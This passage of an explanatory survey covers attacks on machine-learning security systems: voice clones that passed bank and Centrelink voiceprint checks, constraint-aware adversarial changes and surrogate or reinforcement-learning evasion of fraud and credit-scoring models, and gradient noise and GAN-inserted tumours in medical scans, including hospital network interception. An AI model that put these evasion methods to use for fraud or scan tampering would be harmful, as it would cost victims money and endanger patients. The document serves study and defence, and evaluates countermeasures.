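| Santander and Halifax (Vahl) | the registered phone | a radio interview | the stage after the identity check |

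Some of these possessions are easier to steal than others. Dates of birth are often available from data breaches or social media. A Centrelink customer reference number is not usually public, but it appears on government letters, according to YourLifeChoices' *Major security threat in government voice recognition*, so a relative, a flatmate or a mail thief could find it. Vahl's banks recognised the number she was calling from, so she concluded that a criminal would have to steal a customer's phone and keep it unlocked. She considered this far from straightforward but quite possible in a snatch theft. The Lloyds and Centrelink tests are therefore closer to what a stranger could do remotely.

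Vahl's test was the most realistic of the three because the clone's source was a radio interview that anyone could have recorded. The clone passed the check when she played it through studio speakers, and again when she played it at home on an ordinary tablet. Few bank customers have given radio interviews, but many have posted videos of themselves that could be used the same way.

None of the tests yields an attack success rate. The Vice reporter failed several times before he adjusted the clone and got in, so Lloyds evidently did not block voice access after his first failures. Biometric Update notes that the Guardian journalist did not disclose how many attempts he made. Vahl mentions no failures, but two banks are too few to estimate a rate.

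All three journalists also called about their own accounts. Biometric Update observes that checks on a caller's location might stop many frauds but would not stop the account's owner. The chance that a thief succeeds is roughly

*P(has the other details) × P(clone matches) × P(detector misses it) × P(no other check stops the call)*

where each probability assumes success at the earlier stages. The tests show that the two middle terms are well above zero. They say little about the last one, which the banks emphasise.

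The Centrelink test attracted attention partly because so many people used the service. Guardian Australia reported that 3.8 million Centrelink clients and more than 7.1 million tax office users had voiceprints. Services Australia had counted only 1.2 million in March 2020, according to iTnews' *Services Australia's voice biometrics library passes 1.2 million*. The journalist reached only his Centrelink account. Cyber Daily's *Free voice AI can be used for Centrelink fraud* reports that the tax office also used Nuance's technology. The tax office may well have had the same weakness, but the test did not establish that.

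The incident database's entry contains two mistakes. It dates the test to "shortly after voiceprint was deployed", although more than a million people had enrolled three years earlier, and a machine-generated label marks the intent as "unintentional". A search for deliberate attacks could therefore miss the entry.

### The operators' replies

Lloyds told Vice that it knew of the threat from synthetic voices and was deploying countermeasures, but had seen no case of anyone using one to defraud its customers. It also said that Voice ID had significantly reduced telephone banking fraud. Santander told Vahl that it had "not seen any fraud as a result of the use of voice ID". Halifax called the check an "optional security measure" and spoke of a "layered approach", in almost the same words as Lloyds. The two brands belong to one banking group, and Lloyds says that its Voice ID also serves Bank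 of Scotland plc, the company behind Halifax. The British tests may therefore have covered only two separate systems.

All three banks argued that a voice check is safer than traditional security questions, and the argument has some merit. Criminals buy and guess the answers to security questions, and most of them have no clone of the customer's voice. HSBC (2021) credited its system, which had 2.8 million active users, with preventing almost £249 million of attempted fraud in a year, while the rate of attempted telephone fraud halved. But this was the bank's own estimate, made before voice cloning became cheap. Customers also cannot change their voice if it is cloned, as they could a stolen password.

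In the ombudsman's case about the crackling line, Santander's procedures required a further check: the adviser had to call the customer back on her registered number before making a £300 transfer. This would have stopped a thief who had only a clone of her voice, but not one who had also stolen her phone, because the phone would pass both the check on the incoming number and the return call.

Operators were more cautious in their replies to journalists than they are with customers. Santander promised in its *Telephone Banking* in August 2025 that Voice ID would recognise an impersonator or a recording, although Vahl had got in by playing it a recording of a cloned voice. Services Australia still makes much the same promise. HSBC writes in its *Telephone banking* that fraudsters "can't replicate your voice", and Ulster Bank assures customers in *Voice ID* that "nobody can copy your voiceprint".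 A customer who believes this has no reason to ask for an extra check. Lloyds does advise people who speak through a voice synthesiser not to enrol, because some synthesisers share the same voice.

In *DRN-5929733*, a Financial Ombudsman Service decision from early 2026, a customer complained that the voice check at first direct, an HSBC brand, struggled with regional accents. The ombudsman rejected the complaint partly because Voice ID "cannot be guessed or imitated like a password or PIN", an idea that also appears in marketing. The case did not concern voice cloning and the decision cites no evidence on it, so the decision is not a finding that the system resists clones.

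### Voiceprints in 2026

Most of these operators have kept their voice checks. Services Australia was still inviting Centrelink customers to enrol in November 2026. The Australian Taxation Office continues to enrol and verify callers under its *Privacy notice* (2026), published in January. Lloyds still offered Voice ID in November 2026, AIB in August, Ulster Bank in July and HSBC in May. Santander offered it in August 2025, but its position in 2026 is less certain. None of the operators has announced a specific fix in response to the journalists' tests.

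Critics wanted organisations to go further. Rachel Tobac, head of the security company SocialProof Security, told Vice that they should switch to methods such as multi-factor authentication as soon as possible. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025 that he was terrified that some financial institutions still accepted a voiceprint as authentication, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Says AI Has ‘Defeated’ Bank Voice ID Protections*. He was describing what the technology could do and did not report a theft.

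The industry has moved towards combining voice checks with other checks. American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better* describes banks working on pairing the voice with a PIN or security question and on adding deepfake detection. Microsoft scheduled a new voice check for call centres for release on 15 September 2026, and its *Dynamics 365 Contact Center* (2026) lists one-time passwords as an optional addition. A business that leaves them out could still rely mainly on the voice.

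### No confirmed criminal bypass

No police force, court, regulator or operator is known to have confirmed that a criminal passed a voiceprint check with a cloned voice. The large thefts that police have confirmed are of another kind, because the false voice or face deceived a person:

- In Hong Kong, an employee made 15 transfers worth about US$26 million after video calls with fake senior officers, as reported in Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024).
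- In Singapore, an employee sent more than US$499,000 from his company's HSBC account in March 2025 after a video conference with a fake chief executive. Most of the money went on to Hong Kong accounts, according to Singapore Police Force's *Singapore and Hong Kong police force recover over $670000 in a scam* (2025).
- A cloned voice of a financial manager persuaded a Hong Kong merchant to transfer HK$145 million, according to Lo, in *Hongkongers lose HK$200 million to scams in a week, AI voice-cloning used*. The US$25.7 million in that report is the total for all online scams in one week, not the proceeds of a single theft.

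A post in a consumer forum thread, *Secure use of voice recognition for access*, quotes a warning from Britain's National Trading Standards that criminals clone voices to set up unauthorised direct debits by phone. The quoted passage does not mention a voiceprint check, so the cloned voices may be used to deceive staff rather than an automated system.

The banks' statements that they have seen no such fraud carry some weight, since they investigate customers' complaints. But a cloned voice that passes the check is recorded as an ordinary successful login. To discover the fraud, a bank would need a complaint, a recording of the call and someone able to analyse it. The Australian agencies keep some of the material needed for such an investigation. Services Australia retains the enrolment recording after a customer deletes a voiceprint, and the tax office may use an anonymised voiceprint in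 fraud investigations for up to 18 months after a deletion request. The tax office also creates voiceprints in some cases of suspected unauthorised access to tax records, presumably to recognise the same impostor on another call.

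## Getting fraudulent transactions and loan applications past scoring models

A bank that has accepted a caller's face or voice can still refuse the caller's request. Its models score each payment for the risk of fraud and each loan application for the risk of default. These models take tabular data (rows of numbers and categories) as input, so an attacker has to change the entries in a row to get past them. Most research on adversarial examples deals with images, where an attacker can change every pixel slightly without ruining the picture. An attacker has much less freedom to change the entries in a payment or loan application.

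### From a payment to a score

When a customer sends money online, the bank receives a few raw fields, such as the amount, the time, the customer's IP address and the recipient's account number. Software combines these with the customer's past payments to produce aggregated features. *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, 2020) used dozens of them, including the number of payments in the past hour, the total over the past 30 days and whether the recipient was new. Aggregated features expose patterns that no single payment shows. If a thief splits €10,000 into 24 hourly payments of about €417, each amount looks ordinary, but the daily count and total grow with every transfer.

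The model that turns the row into a score is often a collection of decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the amount exceeds €2,000 and whether the recipient is new, and ends in a score. A random forest trains many trees on random parts of the data and combines their results. Boosted trees are trained in sequence, each to correct the errors of the earlier ones. A neural network passes the fields through layers of weighted sums. Its score changes smoothly with each numerical field, so an attacker who has the weights can compute a gradient. A tree's score has no useful gradient because it moves in jumps.

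The threshold depends partly on how many staff the bank has. Carminati and colleagues report that a bank can usually inspect about 1% of its monthly transactions, so they ranked payments by score and treated the top 1% as fraud. A fraudulent payment can pass such a system while still looking suspicious, as long as it scores below the payments at the top of the list. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar arrangement for card payments, in which hand-written rules and a model together pick the alerts that investigators see. Because nobody looks at most of the payments that the software passes, attackers don't need to make their changes invisible to the human eye, as they would with a medical scan.

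A loan application goes through similar steps but uses different fields. The applicant states an income, a purpose and an amount. A credit bureau, a company that keeps records of people's debts, supplies the borrowing history, and the lender sets the interest rate.

### Fields that have to agree

*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 studies and sets out the rules an altered record must obey. Some fields, such as date of birth, are fixed. Others allow only certain values, so an age must be a whole number within a plausible range and a card can't be partly Visa and partly Mastercard. Some fields also depend on each other, so a total debt must equal the sum of its parts.

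The instalment on a loan is a good example of dependence. If *L* is the amount borrowed, *r* the monthly interest rate and *n* the number of months, the monthly instalment is

*M = L · r(1 + r)ⁿ / ((1 + r)ⁿ − 1)*

A hypothetical loan of $10,000 over 36 months at 1% a month has a monthly instalment of $332.14. An attack designed for images would treat the amount and the instalment as independent numbers. It might lower the amount to $9,800 and raise the instalment to $340 because those changes improve the score. But the correct instalment on $9,800 is $325.50, so a simple check would reject the record before it reached the model.

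A better attack recalculates the instalment after every small change to the amount, before checking the score again. If the attacker corrects the instalment only at the end, the final record may no longer fool the model, because the attacker chose the earlier changes using scores for records that could not exist.

Applicants also have limited control. They can change the loan amount, term, purpose and stated income, but not the interest rate or their debt history. It isn't always clear that such a change deceives the lender. Overstating income does, but an applicant who lowers their request slightly to $9,800 and receives that amount has taken a smaller loan, so a slightly better score may be correct. In a related example from Dyrmishi and colleagues, switching an applicant's status from employed to unemployed changes only one field but should change the lender's decision.

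Bank transfers are even harder to alter by calculation, because the model's inputs are aggregated features and the attacker can submit only raw payments. The calculation might require three payments in a day that total €500 and average €80, which is impossible. In the setting Carminati and colleagues studied, the thief fully controlled only the amount and time of a payment. The recipient was usually a money mule, who receives stolen money and passes it on, and the bank's software would detect that the customer had never paid that account before.

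A card thief may not know all the fields that affect a transaction's score. Lunghi and colleagues divide these fields into those the attacker chooses, such as the amount; those the attacker knows but can't change, such as card details; and those hidden from the attacker, such as earlier payments at the same shop.

### Why accuracy misleads

One public dataset contains 284,807 European card payments from 2013, of which 492, or 0.17%, were fraudulent. A model that approved all of them would be right 99.83% of the time. Researchers therefore use recall, the share of frauds the model catches, and precision, the share of its alerts that are really frauds.

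In *Foe for Fraud*, Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show that an attack can make a model miss many more frauds while barely changing its accuracy. They trained a logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted fields to estimate a probability, on 80% of these payments and attacked it on the rest. Recall fell from 0.92 to 0.56, while accuracy stayed at 0.99. The test portion held about 57,000 payments and only about a hundred frauds, so missing another 35 changed accuracy by roughly 0.06 of a percentage point. Precision was only 0.17 even before the attack, so about five in six alerts concerned honest customers.

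Precision and recall both depend on the threshold. PR-AUC summarises them over all thresholds as the area under the curve that plots precision against recall. A perfect ranking of payments by risk gives a PR-AUC of 1, and a random ranking gives roughly the share of payments that are fraudulent. If that share is 3.5%, a PR-AUC of 0.4 can be a respectable result.

### FraudBench

*FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model's apparent strength depends on how the tester handles the rules. The study uses four public datasets. CCFD contains the European card payments that Fok and colleagues used, IEEE-CIS contains online payments, and Sparkov contains simulated card payments. The fourth, from the American loan platform Lending Club, records whether borrowers defaulted, so it tests credit risk, not payment fraud.

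The three model families were XGBoost (a widely used boosted-tree library), a neural network with two hidden layers, and an ensemble that averaged the predictions of those two and a logistic regression. The main attack was white-box and followed the neural network's gradient for ten steps. It could change each numerical field by at most a tenth of that field's standard deviation.

Zeng and colleagues ran this attack under three protocols:

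- The unconstrained protocol lets the attack change anything and keeps every altered record.
- The filtering protocol runs the same attack, then discards the records that break a rule.
- The constraint-aware protocol repairs the record after each step, as in the instalment example. A stricter version also freezes the fields that a borrower or payer could not change.

The table gives the number of feasible flips, averaged over three runs. A feasible flip is an altered record that changed the neural network's prediction and obeyed every rule the benchmark checks. The unconstrained and filtering protocols share a column because they start from the same altered records.

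| Dataset | Records | Frauds or defaults | Unconstrained or filtered | Rules built in | Rules built in, other fields frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 1,340,968 | 20.0% | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS | 590,540 | 3.5% | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Sparkov | 1,296,675 | 0.6% | 0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |
| CCFD | 284,807 | 0.17% | 0 | not run | not run |

The 3.7 for Lending Club offers little reassurance because it is low mostly as a result of a clumsy attack. The attack changes the loan amount, the rate and the instalment separately, so they almost never satisfy the exact formula that links them. The filter then discards nearly all the altered records, including ones that a small correction would have made valid.

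The model was about equally vulnerable to each version of the attack. Zeng and colleagues report that valid records accounted for 73.2% of changed predictions with the rules built in and 100% when the other fields were also frozen. Dividing the counts of valid records by these shares gives about 2,830 changed predictions in both cases. The PR-AUC was also the same, at 0.105, for the unconstrained and constraint-aware attacks.

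The attacker with less freedom achieved more feasible flips, probably because recalculating the instalment doesn't fix violations of other rules, such as the rule that a borrower can't have more open accounts than accounts in total. The account counts come from credit records, so freezing them keeps them valid. The fields the borrower could still alter were evidently enough to change the predictions.

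Freezing fields had the opposite effect on IEEE-CIS. That dataset's rules mainly concern categories, and repairing the categories raised the count from zero to 93.7, out of roughly 200 changed predictions. Only 4.3 remained once Zeng and colleagues also froze the fields that a payer can't reach. The neural network's PR-AUC was 0.412 under this attack, close to the 0.433 it reached without one, apparently because it relied on information that the payment platform generates itself, such as internal risk features. A bank's or lender's exposure therefore depends on how much its model relies on fields that outsiders can change.

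Unconstrained tests can be badly misleading. In one on Sparkov data, the neural network's PR-AUC fell from 0.626 to 0.005, but none of the records that changed a prediction were valid.

The count of 2,832.3 covers every prediction that changed, not just bad loans that were approved. It includes good borrowers whose altered records made them look like defaulters, which no applicant would want. The PR-AUC of 0.105 is well below the 0.20 that a random ranking would give, so the attack probably pushed many loans in each direction. If the test set was a fifth of the 10% sample that the researchers used, it held about 26,800 loans, and the attack changed the predictions for about 11% of them.

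The limit on changes also has little to do with money. Zeng and colleagues call it a stress test and want future work to count profit and cost. The limit rules out some changes that a real applicant could easily make, such as picking a different loan purpose from a menu. The software stores a category as a row of zeros and ones, and an attack that may change each number by only 0.1 can't turn one valid category into another.

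### Trees, neural networks and two defences

The main results cover only the neural network, because the attack behind them needs a gradient. To compare all three model families, Zeng and colleagues used Square Attack, a black-box method that tries random changes and keeps the useful ones. On Lending Club data, it changed an average of 290.3 predictions for XGBoost, compared with 2,797.3 for the neural network and 2,836.3 for the ensemble.

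XGBoost did not hold up as well on IEEE-CIS, where its PR-AUC under the unconstrained attack was 0.037, the worst of the three models. The neural network's was the best at 0.109. Filtering reversed the order and put XGBoost first at 0.548. Zeng and colleagues warn that a bank's choice of model can therefore depend on the protocol. But the neural network's score after filtering, 0.432, is almost identical to its score with no attack, so the ranking after filtering may largely reflect which model is better at judging unaltered payments.

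A third method, HopSkipJump, uses only the model's final decision. Because it takes so long to run, the researchers used it only as a partial cross-check on XGBoost. It reduced the model's PR-AUC on CCFD to 0.002, compared with 0.774 under Square Attack, so the apparent strength of boosted trees depends a good deal on the attack. However, CCFD is a poor basis for any ranking because its test sample contains only about ten frauds. The researchers also did not run Square Attack with the rules built in, so it is still unclear how well boosted trees resist a constraint-aware attacker, which many banks would want to know.

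The benchmark also tests defences. Adversarial training adds attacked records, with their correct labels, to the training data. The simple form of input validation that Zeng and colleagues tried clips any number more than three standard deviations from the average back to that limit. The table shows the neural network's PR-AUC under the strictest version of the attack.

| Dataset | No attack, no defence | Attack, no defence | Attack, adversarial training | Attack, clipping |
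|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.433 | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 |
| Sparkov | 0.626 | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 |

Adversarial training was the strongest defence on all three datasets and recovered the entire loss on Lending Club. Clipping had no effect there and made results worse on the other two. It doesn't stop the attack because a change of a tenth of a standard deviation hardly ever pushes a value past the limit of three standard deviations. But clipping does remove genuine extremes, and an unusually large payment may be what reveals a fraud.

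The result for adversarial training somewhat overstates the protection it gives, because the researchers trained the model on the same kind of attack, at the same strength, that they used to test it. The training did not cover attacks that change a category or make bigger changes. On CCFD, where the benchmark has no rules to build in, adversarial training did not help, and the ensemble scored highest at 0.794. The ensemble did badly on the other datasets, scoring only 0.030 on IEEE-CIS, so averaging several models does not work as a general defence.

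A smaller study found a similar effect. In *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, Baviskar (2025) attacked a neural network for credit scoring with changes half as large. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen good borrower, fell from 0.735 to 0.658. Baviskar estimates that the expected loss on the loans would rise by about 5%, and found that adversarial training helped. The study is by a single independent researcher and assumes that the attacker has the model's weights, so it adds only modest support.

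### Attacks without the bank's model

Few criminals have access to the weights of a bank's model. They could instead train their own model, called a surrogate, and design attacks against it that might also fool the bank's, but training a surrogate takes data. Carminati, Polino and colleagues built a tool that disguises frauds as a customer's normal behaviour and tested it on data from one of the largest Italian banks (*Security evaluation of a banking fraud analysis system*, 2018). Two years later, the same group compared six detectors.

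The 2020 study by Carminati and colleagues used about a million real transactions from a banking group, with one set from 2012 and 2013 and another from 2014 and 2015. The data contained no known frauds, so the researchers generated some with the help of banking experts. They trained the detectors on the newer set and the simulated thief's surrogate model on the older one. The thief also had a month of each victim's payment records, which a real thief would need malware on the victim's device or stolen login details to get. Software generated candidate payments at various times, the surrogate scored them, and the thief sent only those it classified as legitimate.

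The thief followed one of three plans for each victim: 20 payments of €2,500, ten of €10,000 or five of €15,000. The ranges in the table cover all three. The second column gives the share of ordinary synthetic frauds that each detector missed in earlier tests. This is a rough baseline because those frauds differed in amount and timing.

| Detector | Ordinary frauds missed | Thief's payments that passed | Victims for whom the bank had at least one alert |
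|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 3.8% | 60–63% | 68–93% |
| XGBoost | 6.4% | 80–87% | 26–69% |
| Active learning | 10.3% | 54–84% | 36–100% |
| Neural network | 13.3% | 85–89% | 22–44% |
| Logistic regression | 53.8% | 98–100% | 0–5% |
| BankSealer | 88.5% | 75–95% | 6–26% |

(The active-learning detector combines a search for unusual payments with a random forest that learns from analysts' verdicts.)

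The random forest is better evidence than BankSealer that surrogates work, since its miss rate rose from about 4% to at least 60%. BankSealer was in use at the bank that worked with the researchers, but it already missed 88.5% of ordinary frauds because the researchers kept the bank analysts' settings, which mainly flagged transactions from abroad. A thief who gets 75% to 95% of payments past it has therefore gained little or nothing from the surrogate.

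The shares in the third column also leave out payments that the thief never sent. The surrogate rejected 30% to 50% of the planned payments, so the thief stole much less than the percentages suggest. The abstract gives a range of 60% to 100% for payments that passed, but the full results go down to 45%, for the active-learning detector against a thief who also had the bank's training data. Extra knowledge of this kind made surprisingly little difference. Thieves with less knowledge sometimes got every payment past the logistic regression, but only a thief who knew everything did so against all six detectors, because this thief could test each payment on an exact copy of the detector and send only the ones it accepted.

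Carminati and colleagues also calculated adversarial examples directly, using gradients to alter fraudulent transactions until their own neural network classified them as legitimate. This worked 99.3% of the time, but a random forest trained on the same data misclassified only 16.1% of the results. The examples were altered rows of aggregated features, so even the successful ones may not correspond to payments that anyone could make.

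Fok and colleagues report a far higher transfer rate. Of the 36 altered frauds that their logistic regression misclassified, a random forest also misclassified 34, or 94%. The sample is tiny, and the two models again shared training data. The attack was also blunt, moving every field by 2.2 regardless of the field's usual range, whereas the gradient method of Carminati and colleagues changed one field at a time and stopped once its own network misclassified the record. A record pushed far past one model's boundary is more likely to lie past another's too, which may explain much of the gap between 94% and 16.1%.

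A fraudster could not have made the changes either. To protect customers, the dataset's publishers had combined the original fields into 28 abstract components, whose values a buyer cannot choose. In the one example printed by Fok and colleagues, the attack reduced the amount from 19.73 to 17.53, which a buyer could do, but it also changed all 28 components by the same 2.2.

Lunghi and colleagues designed an attack that needs neither training data nor the customer's history. It uses reinforcement learning, in which software tries different choices and shifts towards those that earn a reward. Each trial is a payment with a stolen card. Facebook can frustrate this kind of trial and error by delaying its verdict on a message, but a shop needs an answer while the customer waits.

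The test closest to a card thief's position hid all the history fields. The attack succeeded in 80% of its first 300 attempts against a neural network and 97% of its first 4,000. Against a random forest, it succeeded in 24% and 28%, close to the 26% for simply imitating typical payments. The system may block a card when it refuses a payment, so the thief could have lost about 60 cards in the first 300 attempts on the neural network and about 2,900 in the 4,000 attempts on the random forest.

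These results come from synthetic payments. On the European card data, the random forest usually let through about 90% of the attempts, but the researchers had to choose at random which of the data's abstract components the attacker could set. They also balanced all their datasets so that half the payments were fraudulent, so the models' thresholds are unlike a bank's.

All these experiments attack a model that stays the same. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) notes that most published attacks assume this, while many real applications process a continuous stream of data. Banks retrain their detectors, so a pattern that works one month may fail the next. Retraining can also help the thief if undetected frauds enter the new training data labelled as legitimate.

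### What fraudsters are known to do

Criminals' actual methods are less well documented than laboratory attacks, and much of the evidence is second-hand. Carminati and colleagues worked with banking experts to create synthetic frauds based on two common schemes. In one, the thief steals login details and one-time passwords and sends money from their own device. In the other, malware on the victim's device hijacks a transfer the victim is making. The transfer then comes from the victim's own internet address and session, so the thief does not need to calculate how to imitate the victim.

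Imitating a cardholder's spending habits seems to be less common. Lunghi and colleagues cite earlier research in which most card fraudsters did not appear to adapt to the cardholder's behaviour before their first fraud with a newly stolen card. That would make sense, because someone who buys or copies a card number usually can't see what its owner spends.

There is better evidence that fraudsters split a sum into several payments, though it again comes from experts rather than case files. Carminati and colleagues describe the typical bank fraudster as making either one large transfer or several smaller ones. Their simulation suggests that splitting helps only against some systems. The random forest raised at least one alert for 93% of victims with 20 payments of €2,500 and for 68% with five payments of €15,000, because every extra payment is another chance of being caught. BankSealer raised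 at least one alert for 6% of victims with the 20 smaller payments and for 26% with the five larger ones.

Card thieves commonly make a small purchase to check whether a stolen number still works. They learn little from a successful purchase about when a fraud model would block a larger one. Neither Carminati and colleagues nor Lunghi and colleagues document criminals using small payments to find a model's threshold.

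The clearest example for loan applications is the forged proofs of income from the Hong Kong group that police arrested in 2023. Income is a feasible input to change because applicants state it themselves and lenders rely on it. The group did not need a model's gradients to know that a higher income looks better, but most of its loan applications failed.

None of these studies reports a confirmed incident in which a criminal calculated an adversarial example to get a payment or loan application past a bank's model. Apruzzese and colleagues found none in any other sector either in their database search. Carminati and colleagues give two reasons why bank fraudsters might not use even the simpler surrogate method. Bank data are very hard to obtain, and each victim brings a high risk of discovery and prosecution if the detector is good.

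## Altering medical images to change an AI reading

An attacker who can access a medical image file faces almost none of the rules that limit changes to a loan application. They can add calculated, invisible noise that misleads only the AI model. They can also change what the image shows, for example by adding a tumour, which may mislead the radiologist as well. Researchers have done both in laboratory studies, and one team also intercepted scans inside a working hospital.

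### How small changes add up

A diagnostic classifier turns pixel values into a score for a disease. During training, software adjusts the model's weights to reduce its error on images with known diagnoses. The gradient method turns this calculation round. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the pixels to increase the error:

*x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))*

Here *x* is the original image, *y* the correct diagnosis and *θ* the model's weights. The loss *L* measures the model's error, and its gradient *∇ₓL* contains one number for each pixel. The sign function keeps only the sign of each number, so the attack brightens a pixel by *ε* if brightening raises the error and darkens it by *ε* if darkening does.

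A very simple classifier might take an image of 100 by 100 pixels, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), multiply each of the 10,000 values by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, and add up the results to get a score. It reports disease if the score is above zero. An attacker could raise every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and lower every other pixel by 0.01. Each change adds 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 to the score, so all 10,000 add 1. A healthy image that scored −0.5 would now score 0.5, and the classifier would report disease, although each pixel changed by only 1% of the range from black to white.

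Random noise of the same strength as the calculated change would typically shift the model's output by only about 0.01, a hundredth as much, because the effects of the individual pixel changes mostly cancel out. Testing a model on grainy images therefore won't reveal the weakness. The calculated change also has less effect when there are fewer inputs. For a record with 30 fields and the same weights, it would shift the output by only 0.003.

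A neural network behaves much like a single weighted sum, but only over a small region, so the attacker takes a small step, recalculates the gradient and steps again. After each step, the attacker pulls back any pixel that has moved more than *ε* from its original value. This repeated version is called projected gradient descent.

### Three medical classifiers

Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, tested the repeated version on three classifiers they had built to resemble leading published systems. One detected diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, one a collapsed lung in chest X-rays and one melanoma in close-up photographs of skin. For the black-box tests, they calculated the noise on a second, independently trained model and transferred it to the target. They also tested patches, visible stickers that an attacker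 optimises once and can then place on any image. The table shows the share of images that each classifier still labelled correctly.

| Images | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Noise, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Noise, transferred | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Patch, transferred | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch taken from a real image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

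In the control (last row), covering part of the picture with a piece of another patient's image did far less damage than a calculated patch, so the calculation matters.

The attacks transferred from the second model are closer to what an outsider could do, but that model had the same architecture as the target, which a real attacker would have to find out or guess. Even with matching architectures, the target still classified more than a third of the skin images correctly after the noise was added. Finlayson and colleagues argue that guessing the architecture is easier in medicine than elsewhere, because most developers adapt one of a few standard networks and publish which one they used. None of the three models was in clinical use.

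Later researchers have suggested that medical images are easier to attack than everyday photographs. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025) reports that Ma and colleagues found this in a direct comparison and attributed it to the fine detail in medical images and to networks larger than the task needs. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers*, a 2026 study of malaria microscopy, cites other researchers who point instead to the standardised look of scans. It also cites experiments in which gradient attacks made models drastically worse at reading X-rays and CT scans for COVID-19 and pneumonia. The weakness has persisted in specialised classifiers, but these experiments don't show how well it carries over to approved products or to general models that read both images and text.

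### Painting a tumour in or out

In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) changed the anatomy shown in CT scans instead of adding noise. They used a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator learns to fill in a missing part of an image, and the discriminator learns to distinguish the result from a real scan. To tamper with a lung scan, the software cuts out a small cube, blanks its centre and uses the generator to fill it in. The generator adds a nodule, a round mass that can indicate cancer, if it was trained on large nodules, and tissue that looks healthy if it was trained on tiny, harmless ones. The training data came from a free collection of 888 scans.

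The team then tested three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, and an AI model that had won a $1 million lung cancer competition in 2017. In the first trial, the radiologists diagnosed 80 scans without knowing that the software had altered 60 of them. They found cancer in 99% of the patients with added nodules and declared 94% of those with erased nodules healthy. The team explained the attack before the second trial, but the radiologists still misdiagnosed 60% of the patients with added nodules and 87% of those with erased ones.

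The drop from 99% to 60% suggests that a warning helps readers correctly diagnose scans with added tumours, but the evidence is weak. In the second trial, three readers each diagnosed only five scans of each altered type, and they got nine of 15 diagnoses wrong for added tumours and 13 of 15 for erased ones. The results section gives higher error rates after the warning, 70% and 90%, apparently because it averages in the AI model's results. The 94% figure is also doubtful, since the paper's count by patient is 81 of 90 readings, or 90%. Mirsky and colleagues also report that the AI model misdiagnosed every altered patient, but their detailed results show that it found cancer in four of the 30 patients with erased nodules.

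Warning radiologists about tampering also makes them doubt genuine scans. Mirsky and colleagues saw a significant number of false alarms and low confidence in the second trial, and concluded that a radiologist might choose not to report a suspicion. The radiologists did better against cruder forgeries, in which the software pasted in a nodule from another scan. One of them recognised all ten fakes but also rejected three of ten genuine scans.

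Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, applied a similar technique to mammograms. They counted only images that their AI model had judged correctly before the change. Erasing a cancer fooled the model in 42 of 44 cases, and adding one fooled it in 209 of 319. The combined success rate of 69.1% mostly reflects the added cancers, because far more of the images were healthy. The model was also weak on the unaltered images, where it missed 30 of 74 real cancers. Five breast radiologists, asked only whether each image was real, spotted between 29% and 71% of the fakes.

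The models in these two studies may not have failed. If a scan shows a convincing tumour, a model that reports one has read the picture correctly, just as the Shanghai tax platform correctly matched a face in a false video. Training the model to resist noise would not help, because the hospital needs to know whether the scan on the screen is the one the scanner made.

### Reaching the scan

Hospitals store scans in a picture archiving and communication system (PACS), a network whose central server receives images from the scanners and passes them to radiologists. Mirsky and colleagues tested one hospital's PACS with its permission. They took 30 seconds to covertly connect a small device between a CT scanner's workstation and the network, then scanned a medical dummy and captured the images on their way to the server. They could read the images because the hospital did not effectively encrypt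 them. Within ten minutes, the device had also collected the usernames and passwords of more than 27 staff members.

The test on the hospital's live system demonstrated interception but not a false diagnosis. The altered scans that deceived the radiologists came from the public collection and never passed through the hospital. The team informed the hospital and its software supplier. The supplier, which had more than 2,000 installations, replied that encrypting this traffic was "not common practice". The paper does not describe a fix. It dates from 2019, and some hospitals may have improved their network security since.

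### X-rays from a chatbot

Mirsky and colleagues had to train their own generators, but anyone can now ask a commercial chatbot for a fake X-ray. In a study led by Tordjman (2026), 17 radiologists from six countries looked at 77 radiographs made with ChatGPT and 77 real ones. Seven noticed something artificial before they were told about the fakes. Once all 17 knew, they classified 75% of the images correctly on average, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. According to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), individual scores ranged from 58% to 92% and did not improve with years of experience. The fakes tended to have overly smooth bones and unusually clean fractures.

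The study also tested four multimodal models, which accept both images and text, on the same task. GPT-4o, which had made the fakes, classified 85% of the images correctly and GPT-5 83%, while Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored below 60%. OpenAI's models may detect traces left by their own family of generators. Newer models have since replaced all four. The test also measured only whether a chatbot can recognise a wholly artificial X-ray, not how often a small change to a real one would make it misdiagnose a patient.

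Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, used newer generators from OpenAI and Google to make fake X-rays, some from a written description alone and others from a description and a real, healthy X-ray. Four radiologists detected 56.1% of the first kind but only 34.0% of the second. A real X-ray supplies believable ribs, noise and shading, so the generator only has to add the disease.

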